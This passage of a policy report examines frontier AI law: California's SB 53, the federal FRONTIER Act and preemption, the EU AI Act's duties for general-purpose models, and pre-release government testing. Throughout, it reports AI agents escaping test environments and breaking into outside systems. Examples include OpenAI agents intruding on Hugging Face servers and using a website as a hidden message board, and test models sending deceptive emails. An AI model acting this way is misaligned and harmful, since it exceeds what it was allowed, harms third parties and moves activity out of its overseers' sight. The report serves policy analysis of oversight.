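Singer and colleagues published their report in November 2026, about a year after SB 53 passed. They write that hypothetical risks became documented ones during that year, as models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. They consider the law a critical first step, but they want California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

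They also consider some basic questions unresolved, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. Singer worked on the California study that proposed the approach, and other contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. They know the subject well but are partly assessing their own idea.

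The public cannot yet count the incidents reported under SB 53, because the first official summary is not due until 2027. The best available test of the law is an incident that companies disclosed themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic said the same month that its Claude models had escaped test environments and entered three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

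SB 53 probably did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, the most alarming incident of the law's first year, even though the law was meant to warn the state about dangerous models. Loss of control and theft of model weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Nothing suggests that the attack was a catastrophe on the statute's scale. The remaining category, deception, applies only if the agent deceived OpenAI itself, the evaluation was not designed to provoke that behaviour, and catastrophic risk materially rose. OpenAI would have had a respectable argument that each condition was unmet.

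OpenAI asked California in August to close part of this gap by amending SB 53, Engadget reported. The proposed amendment would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for incidents that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. OpenAI had opposed California's earlier frontier AI bill in 2024.

California Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of September 18 convened experts to consider changes to state law, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The experts were to consider a definition of critical safety incidents broad enough to cover cases like the Hugging Face attack, as well as the placement of independent verifiers inside AI companies' laboratories.

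Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the experts' recommendations, released on November 18, call for the state to set baseline standards for AI companies and for independent bodies to test models through training, development and deployment. The experts also proposed wider incident reporting and state powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Most of these proposals need new legislation. If legislators adopt them, California will have moved in little more than a year from letting companies choose their own standards to setting them itself.

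### Plans that companies write for themselves

Under SB 53, a developer can be penalized for falling short of its own safety plan, so one that promises a great deal takes on more legal risk than a rival with a vague plan. A cautious lawyer might advise both to promise less. The yearly review does not remove this incentive, because the company decides whether its plan needs changing.

Supporters can reply that a weak plan is at least visible. Customers, journalists and legislators can compare it with a competitor's, and the company risks a penalty if it describes its practice falsely. A uniform standard can also become outdated. If the state had told every developer in 2025 which tests to run, companies might now be running tests that newer models have made useless. A minimum standard that officials can update avoids much of this problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress,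 a federal official would issue minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year.

### Who checks

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it does not require anyone to check whether a developer ran the tests it described. The Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking a promise but must first learn of the breach, probably from an employee or a journalist, or after an accident.

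An audit can check either whether a company followed its safety plan or whether the plan is adequate. Suppose the imaginary company's framework promises 200 biology tests before every release. A compliance auditor checks that the company ran all 200 and recorded the results honestly, which is closer to ordinary accounting. A safety auditor judges whether they were the right tests and whether the safeguards are good enough. A company can pass a compliance audit perfectly even if its plan is poor.

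The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make large developers hire an outside party every year to audit compliance with their frameworks. The largest would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to judge continuously whether their precautions were adequate. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if they are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers may struggle to apply this test because nobody has reliable figures for the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

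The developer would choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The bill would forbid either party to have a financial interest in the other, and would require licensed verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This limit on liability removes one of the usual incentives to be thorough, though few firms would take on the work if one missed flaw could bankrupt them.

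The shortage of agreed standards worries industry most. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued in December 2026 that legislators must first decide what an AI audit would measure. Schruers suggested borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. California is trying to develop the auditing profession and the standards at the same time. One recent law there, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and another, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with rules on their independence. Illinois has given itself until 2028, which should help if standards mature by then.

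### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 requires a transparency report only once a developer makes a model available to others, not counting outside evaluators. A company can therefore use a model internally, even to help design its next model, without publishing a report.

The safety framework and the confidential summaries cover internal use, but the company supplies the information in the summaries, and only a few officials receive it, about every three months. A model can change a great deal in that time, and the company may have trained a successor before officials read about a risk.

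Secrecy has a reasonable purpose here, since a public account of how a model evades supervision might help thieves and competitors. The Institute for Progress wants developers to share information about trends and risks in automated AI research, and wants Congress to require transparency about how they manage those risks. This would give a general picture without exposing the details of each model. The California experts' proposal for testing throughout training and development is more demanding, because it would let an outsider examine the model itself while the company could still change its plans.

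Even a strict bill can reopen the gap through its definitions. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to slow or stop. But it covers only incidents that occur outside "structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would do better on this point because its critical safety incidents include any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model, whether or not anyone is hurt.

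### Harms too small for the law

SB 53 concerns only catastrophic risk, so it does not protect job applicants, teenagers who use companion chatbots or people depicted in fake sexual images. Even a flaw that cost a million people $500 each would reach only half of the law's $1 billion damage threshold.

A general duty to report every harmful output would overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services with complaints about products whose makers it does not supervise. California has separate laws on companion chatbots, deepfakes, fraud and privacy, which can put duties on the businesses closest to the harm. SB 53's limit on what developers must report is therefore defensible, as long as other laws cover the remaining harms effectively. The limit is harder to defend for near misses, because a model's escape that injures nobody may be the best warning the state will get, and the present definition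 does not require the developer to report it.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress could replace all three state laws with one of its own, which the technology industry has wanted for some time. The first attempt failed on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

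President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025, told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Neither measure repeals a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who directs EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. To win in court, the government must persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and there is no federal statute on frontier models. The Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI law, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled.

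Political pressure achieved more in Utah. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia that was much like SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

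In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year limit on state ones. The federal rules resembled SB 53 and RAISE, and LawAI notes that they added regular assessments of developers' precautions by independent organisations, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would oversee. During the three years, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model but could have regulated what happened on or after deployment, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

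A safety group told Roll Call that the draft bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the bill's proposed freeze on state laws in a letter, predicting that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court. The sponsors rewrote the bill, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan credits the changes to criticism from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which now supports it.

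That version is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. Its strictest tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The imaginary company, which spends $600 million a year on AI research, would reach the middle tier once its model passed 10^26 operations. It would have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit, but would not need a licensed verifier. Penalties would run up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost about $30 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million.

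In return, Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The bill's official *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. California might still argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not "new" and so fall outside the clause.

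The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends a single standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. That argument is stronger for AI law in general than for these three statutes, which use the same main thresholds and require much the same documents. Their duties fall mainly on companies with over $500 million in revenue, which can afford the lawyers. A patchwork is more of a burden where definitions differ and small businesses must comply, and estimates of its total cost depend heavily on assumptions. California's SB 53 likewise imposes uniformity within the state, overriding any city or county law adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

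### Rules on development and rules on use

Both federal proposals try to separate making a model from using it. Under the June draft, the dividing point was deployment. A state could not have told a developer how to train or test a model, whatever the harm, but it could have regulated the hiring firm, the employer and even the developer's own conduct after release.

The FRONTIER Act limits state rules according to the risk they address as well as the stage they regulate. Its ban on state rules mainly covers duties related to catastrophic risk, and it expressly preserves general laws, rules on deployers and users, protections for minors and states' decisions about their own use of AI. A state could still require an employer to compare interview rates by age. It could apparently also require a developer to test for age bias before release, since bias is not a catastrophic risk. The developer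 might argue that the bill protects state rules on use only if they impose no training or evaluation duties on developers, and a court would have to decide.

Trahan's office published an outline of a different approach on November 19. Under this "floor" preemption, the federal law would override only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. If the outline keeps the same three areas, the versions compare roughly as follows.

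| A state law that requires | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risks in training | Barred for three years | Barred | Survives if more protective |
| A developer to hire an outside auditor for that plan | Probably barred for three years | Barred | Survives if more protective |
| A developer to test for age bias before release | Barred for three years | Probably survives | Probably survives |
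| An employer to check a hiring tool for age bias | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A companion app already on sale to protect minors | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The line is least clear for companies that both develop and deploy models. The FRONTIER Act's preemption section defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, and excludes only a company that is "solely a deployer". States can regulate the 40-person hiring firm freely if it only writes instructions for someone else's model. But if the firm trains the model further on job applications, it may also become a developer and could resist some state rules on that ground.

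The clause on incident reports is also broader than the clauses around it. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not require that the incident threaten a catastrophe or that the model be at the frontier. The bill could thus block a state's reporting rule for a small developer that has no federal duty to report. A state could probably require developers to report suicides linked to their chatbots when the victims are minors, because the bill protects such laws, but might not be able to when they are adults.

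### Prospects for a federal law

A federal floor would preserve California's freedom to tighten SB 53, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. If a state required reports on many kinds of incident within 15 days, and Congress required reports on fewer kinds within three, each law would be stricter in one respect. Companies would also still face some of the differing state rules they want to escape, since states could keep adding requirements above the floor.

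According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan had not released the bill's new text by late November, and Obernolte had not endorsed the changes. The new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which makes a federal limit on how strict state laws can be less likely. Lieu, who joins the House leadership then, would reject such a limit and is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends must start again in the next one.

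Keith reports that at a conference in Washington on December 1, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Fiefia, who won a seat in the Utah Senate this year, plans to bring back a bill there requiring safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

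## The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American state laws in two ways. Some of its duties apply to every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whatever its revenue, and officials can test a model themselves instead of relying on what the developer publishes. Article 53 sets the duties for all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds others for models with systemic risk, usually those trained with more than 10^25 operations. The imaginary company would have to meet both sets, because its model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train.

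The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies have extra time to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began, so the duties may apply to a company's newest model but not yet to its older ones.

### What the hiring firm receives

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a developer to write technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). Developers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

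Each document has a different reader. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for the technical documentation, which covers the model's design, training and energy use. The hiring firm gets a shorter description of the model's purpose, limits, accepted inputs and types of training data. The public gets the training-data summary, which a novelist or a newspaper can use to judge whether the developer probably used their work.

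Suppose the 40-person firm reads in the description that the developer tested the model mainly in English. The firm then knows to check how its tool handles Polish applications before selling it in Warsaw. But Article 53 does not require the developer to test how the model ranks older job applicants, so the firm still has to test this itself by comparing similar applications. The firm's own duties as the maker of a high-risk tool do not start until December 2027.

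If the developer's information is missing or wrong, the firm can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. According to the legal news site Mondaq, a complaint can give the AI Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry, but does not decide whether the developer broke the law. A small firm may hesitate to report a supplier it cannot easily replace.

Supervision is also divided. The AI Office oversees the model and any products that its developer builds on it, while national authorities oversee most products that other companies build on it. If the hiring tool marks down older applicants, a national authority would examine the tool and the AI Office would examine the model, and each might see only part of the problem.

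### The extra duties for systemic risk

Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The evaluation must include adversarial tests, which Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes as organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse the model. For the hospital attack, testers might split a break-in into small, innocent-looking requests and count how many the model helps with.

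The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, which American laws also address. The Commission adds harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, so a developer cannot dismiss a risk merely because it would kill fewer than 50 people.

California penalises a large developer for breaking its own safety plan, while the European Commission can also decide that a developer's plan is inadequate. That power gives better protection against a company that promises little, but it exposes a careful company to an official's judgement on questions where experts have few agreed standards.

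### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice to make the duties more concrete, and the EU published it on July 10, 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

Signing and following the Code is a recognised way for a company to show that it meets the Act's requirements, but signing does not protect a company that breaks the Act. Companies that do not sign have to show compliance by other means, and the Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that they may receive more requests for information.

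Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached.

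A voluntary code cannot add to the Act, so Meta could legally ignore anything in it that the law does not require, but the Code may still become the standard for everyone in practice. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office assumes in its early questions that developers have either signed the Code or complied with all three chapters in another way. His firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office, so he has seen the process from their side. If he is right, Meta's objection has some merit.

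The Code is also stricter than the Act on outside evaluation. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models but does not require them to use outside evaluators. Signatories to the Code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test for systemic risks as well, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed such an assessment, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the added uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

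That exception is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce, but the company decides which evaluators are suitable. The arrangement still requires more of a developer than California does.

### What counts as a reportable incident

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and made the attack public two days later, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said OpenAI had told them before it told the public.

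OpenAI probably didn't have to report to California, because nobody was hurt, but the European duty seems to go further. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody is killed or injured. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

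One reason for doubt is that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be. In May, OpenAI agents used RubyGems, a public library of software packages, to reach the internet. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days that month and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI says its agents only carried out harmless tasks and gathered public information there. It also says it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

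Independent researchers exposed the RubyGems episode in September. OpenAI had not formally reported it to the AI Office, nor had it reported another case, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious" fairly narrowly. The wording allows that interpretation, but the developer then decides which warnings the regulator receives.

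OpenAI's account of the July attack shows why smaller incidents matter. Staff noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but the employees on duty decided the test could continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Neither warning was clearly a serious incident in the legal sense, but a prompt response to either might have prevented the attack.

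### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

An unreleased research model carried out most of the July attack, with some involvement from OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so an attack by an unreleased model alone might fall outside the reporting duty, however much damage it did.

The Commission rejects this view. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around when a product goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, also argue that current rules do not cover testing (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI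 rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

The text gives both sides some support. Article 55 mentions risks that arise from a model's development, which supports the Commission's reading. The research exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", although that phrase fits a planned trial better than an accidental escape. The Commission's reading suits the purpose of the law, since a developer can lose control of a model before selling it. But a court might give more weight to the plain words of the exemption.

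A broad reading could also discourage useful tests. Metz and Stone explain in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to find out how far its models could go. If every failed test could lead to a fine, a cautious company might run fewer tests. Benifei would rather not ban research and wants clearer rules, backed by fines that deter irresponsible conduct. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problem. That would address the danger while letting most research continue.

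### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the imaginary company, 3 percent is $60 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The newcomer with no revenue could face a fine of €15 million, roughly a fifth of what it spends in a year, although the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

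The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on August 29 according to Mondaq or August 24 according to Mätzler. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. These companies had apparently not met a basic duty a year after it began, although some may have had extra time for older models. The other set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

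In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their models' break-ins. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. It received the replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

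On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This argument might avoid part of the dispute over testing, because it concerns the company's efforts to foresee the danger as well as the unreleased model's behavior. As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*) and had not fined anyone under these rules.

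The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. A Commission official told Soares that the whole office had 145 staff, with 38 on the safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The New Indian Express later reported a total of about 125. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

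Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI advised the office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. That would make good use of scarce experts, but less prominent companies could ignore their paperwork with little risk. Politics may also affect what the office does, because most of the leading developers are American. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law.

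### Few signs of the Act on Hugging Face

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for evidence of the Act on Hugging Face, where large companies, small businesses and hobbyists share their work. They collected the platform's public models, datasets and demonstration apps up to early September 2026, a month after fines became possible. They searched about 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe each project), one million discussions and, by their count, 73 million commits (recorded changes to a project). They searched only the titles and messages of the commits.

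The search used the Act's common and full names, its official number and the abbreviation "AIA", and it returned 3,332 records. Two researchers labelled each record separately, agreed on 96 percent of them and settled the rest by discussion. More than half of the records were irrelevant or not in English, and many of these had matched because "aia" is also the code for a language called Arosi. The final set contained 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commits.

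Only about one card in 3,000 mentioned the Act. Four-fifths of those cards made a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some owners declared that their work complied, and others told European users that they were responsible for following the law themselves. The statements were mostly about who was responsible and seldom explained how anyone had met the requirements, so readers could not check them.

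In nine cards, the owners argued that the Act did not apply. One owner relied on the threshold of 10^23 operations as if it were part of the Act, but it comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Users alleged violations in 15 discussion threads, but a single user had opened ten of them, and other people reported that user for spam in three. The commits mostly updated compliance statements, tools for checking compliance or material explaining the law.

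Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that documentation on Hugging Face is inadequate and want the platform to provide templates and automatic checks. Templates would probably help owners who misunderstand the law. The size of the compliance gap is harder to judge because the study did not determine which projects had duties. Many repositories hold datasets, narrow models or lightly modified copies that Article 53 does not cover. A developer can also publish a proper training-data summary without naming the Act.

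The study provides even less evidence about the Act's burden on small developers. It did not measure their time, legal fees or abandoned projects, or compare them with developers elsewhere. Those who did not mention the Act may be hardly affected by it, or may never have heard of it. The search also missed deleted and private projects, so a developer who took a model down because of the Act could be missing from the data. A survey of developers, or repeated counts that tracked withdrawals, would provide better evidence.

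### Launches delayed or withheld in Europe

Companies have held back several AI products in Europe, but the best-known delays came from laws other than the AI Act. Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information, and released it a month later. In June 2024 the same regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta then paused the European launch of its assistant, which arrived in March 2025.

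Competition law led to another delay. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from the EU that year because of rules requiring large platforms to work with rivals' products. European iPhone users got the features in spring 2025. All three products reached Europe before Articles 53 and 55 applied, so those duties could not have caused the delays directly.

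European officials also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, but The New Indian Express attributes that delay to American export control orders. An EU official admitted such a delay could happen again. The AI Office's power to evaluate a model may therefore depend partly on US government decisions.

One of the discussions that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found has a clearer link to the AI Act. In it, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, said they had retired the models partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026 and partly to simplify their range. Users probably lost little if newer models could do the same work, but anyone who had built a product on the old ones would have lost more.

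Company statements are weak evidence of whether regulation delays or prevents European launches. A developer that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulation for a delay it might have chosen anyway, and a developer that quietly drops a launch may never explain why.

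## Government testing and approval before release

European officials can test a general-purpose model, but a developer does not need their permission to release it. Other governments have sought a say before release. If the imaginary company with $2 billion in revenue has a new model almost ready, its legal position depends on which of three systems applies.

| System | May the company refuse the test? | May it launch after a bad result? |
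|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Yes | Yes |
| Mandatory testing | No | Yes, unless another law forbids it |
| Licensing | No | No, it needs official approval |

A licensing law also has to settle what happens when officials are late. If the company must wait for a decision, an understaffed agency can block a harmless model by not making one. A rule that lets the company launch once a deadline passes makes planning easier, but a dangerous model may reach the public before officials have had time to examine it.

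A company may agree to a voluntary test because it fears what officials will do if it refuses. Critics of American policy say this happened in 2026.

### The case for approval

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for strict rules in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once people have a model, and that these abilities spread quickly as others copy or steal the work. They wanted safety standards, reporting duties and an authority with the power to enforce them, possibly through licences. They also warned that licensing could slow innovation and let large companies shape the rules.

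Approval before release matters most for harm that nobody can undo. If a criminal uses a model to copy a hospital's patient records, withdrawing the model the next day does not get the records back.

Outsiders also have more leverage before a launch. A company that needs approval has a reason to answer testers' questions and fix the problems they find. Once millions of people depend on a model, withdrawing it would hurt them, so officials may hesitate even when the danger is real. A rule that applies to every company also protects a cautious one from losing sales to a rival that skips the tests.

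Supporters of approval before release often compare AI models to medicines. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that drug companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration, while AI developers largely judge their own products. But a drug trial tests a specific dose for a specific illness, and a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test. The comparison therefore supports testing for a few severe dangers that can be specified in advance, such as help with biological weapons, better than it supports certifying a model as safe in general.

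### The case against it

A delay holds back good uses along with bad ones. The hospital's own security staff could use a new model to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argues that long delays would give great power to the few people with access and cause a sudden upheaval when the models came out. It also says China's best models are only months behind America's, so blocking an American model would delay public access to its abilities by a year at most.

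Officials who can withhold approval can abuse that power. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes hypothetical cases in which a president gives one political party early access to a powerful model, or holds back a competitor of a company in which the president's family has invested. Secret decisions would make such favouritism hard to detect.

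Large companies can afford lawyers and staff with security clearances to deal with the reviewers. A newcomer with no revenue would find this much harder, and would use up investors' money every month it waited for approval. Customers might also treat approval as a mark of quality and avoid models without it.

Tests before release also poorly predict how models behave in real use, especially agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) that earlier tests might check only whether an agent had booked the right flight and miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

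Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access during cybersecurity tests and switched off some of their safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The institute has since begun building tighter network controls.

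### Testing agreements with five developers

The main American testing body is a small centre in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under President Trump, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign agreements with the centre. These agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In early May 2026 the centre also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

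The agreements are voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first two did not require anyone to publish test results and did not include every frontier company. Hatheway doubts that the centre is independent enough, because it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. But the centre depends on companies' goodwill, so it has to stay on reasonable terms with them.

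Britain has the same difficulty. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' newest models. The institute had helped to test Anthropic's Fable 5 only months earlier.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials with its skill at finding software flaws. The text, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a review process with these steps:

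1. The government develops a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still developing is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive the model.
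4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of improving the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, and the order does not limit how long partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

Because the benchmark measures ability, it could identify the newcomer's small model, which falls below the compute thresholds for frontier models. But the newcomer would have to volunteer for the test. The order's benchmark also measures only cyber abilities, so it might not cover a model that was dangerous only because of its extensive knowledge of biology.

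Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads the clause as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", but points out that a mandatory system would need exactly this kind of benchmark. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers might not know in advance whether their models were covered, that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria, and that voluntary review could become an expectation.

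### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a different power, export control, to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The directive covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

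Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

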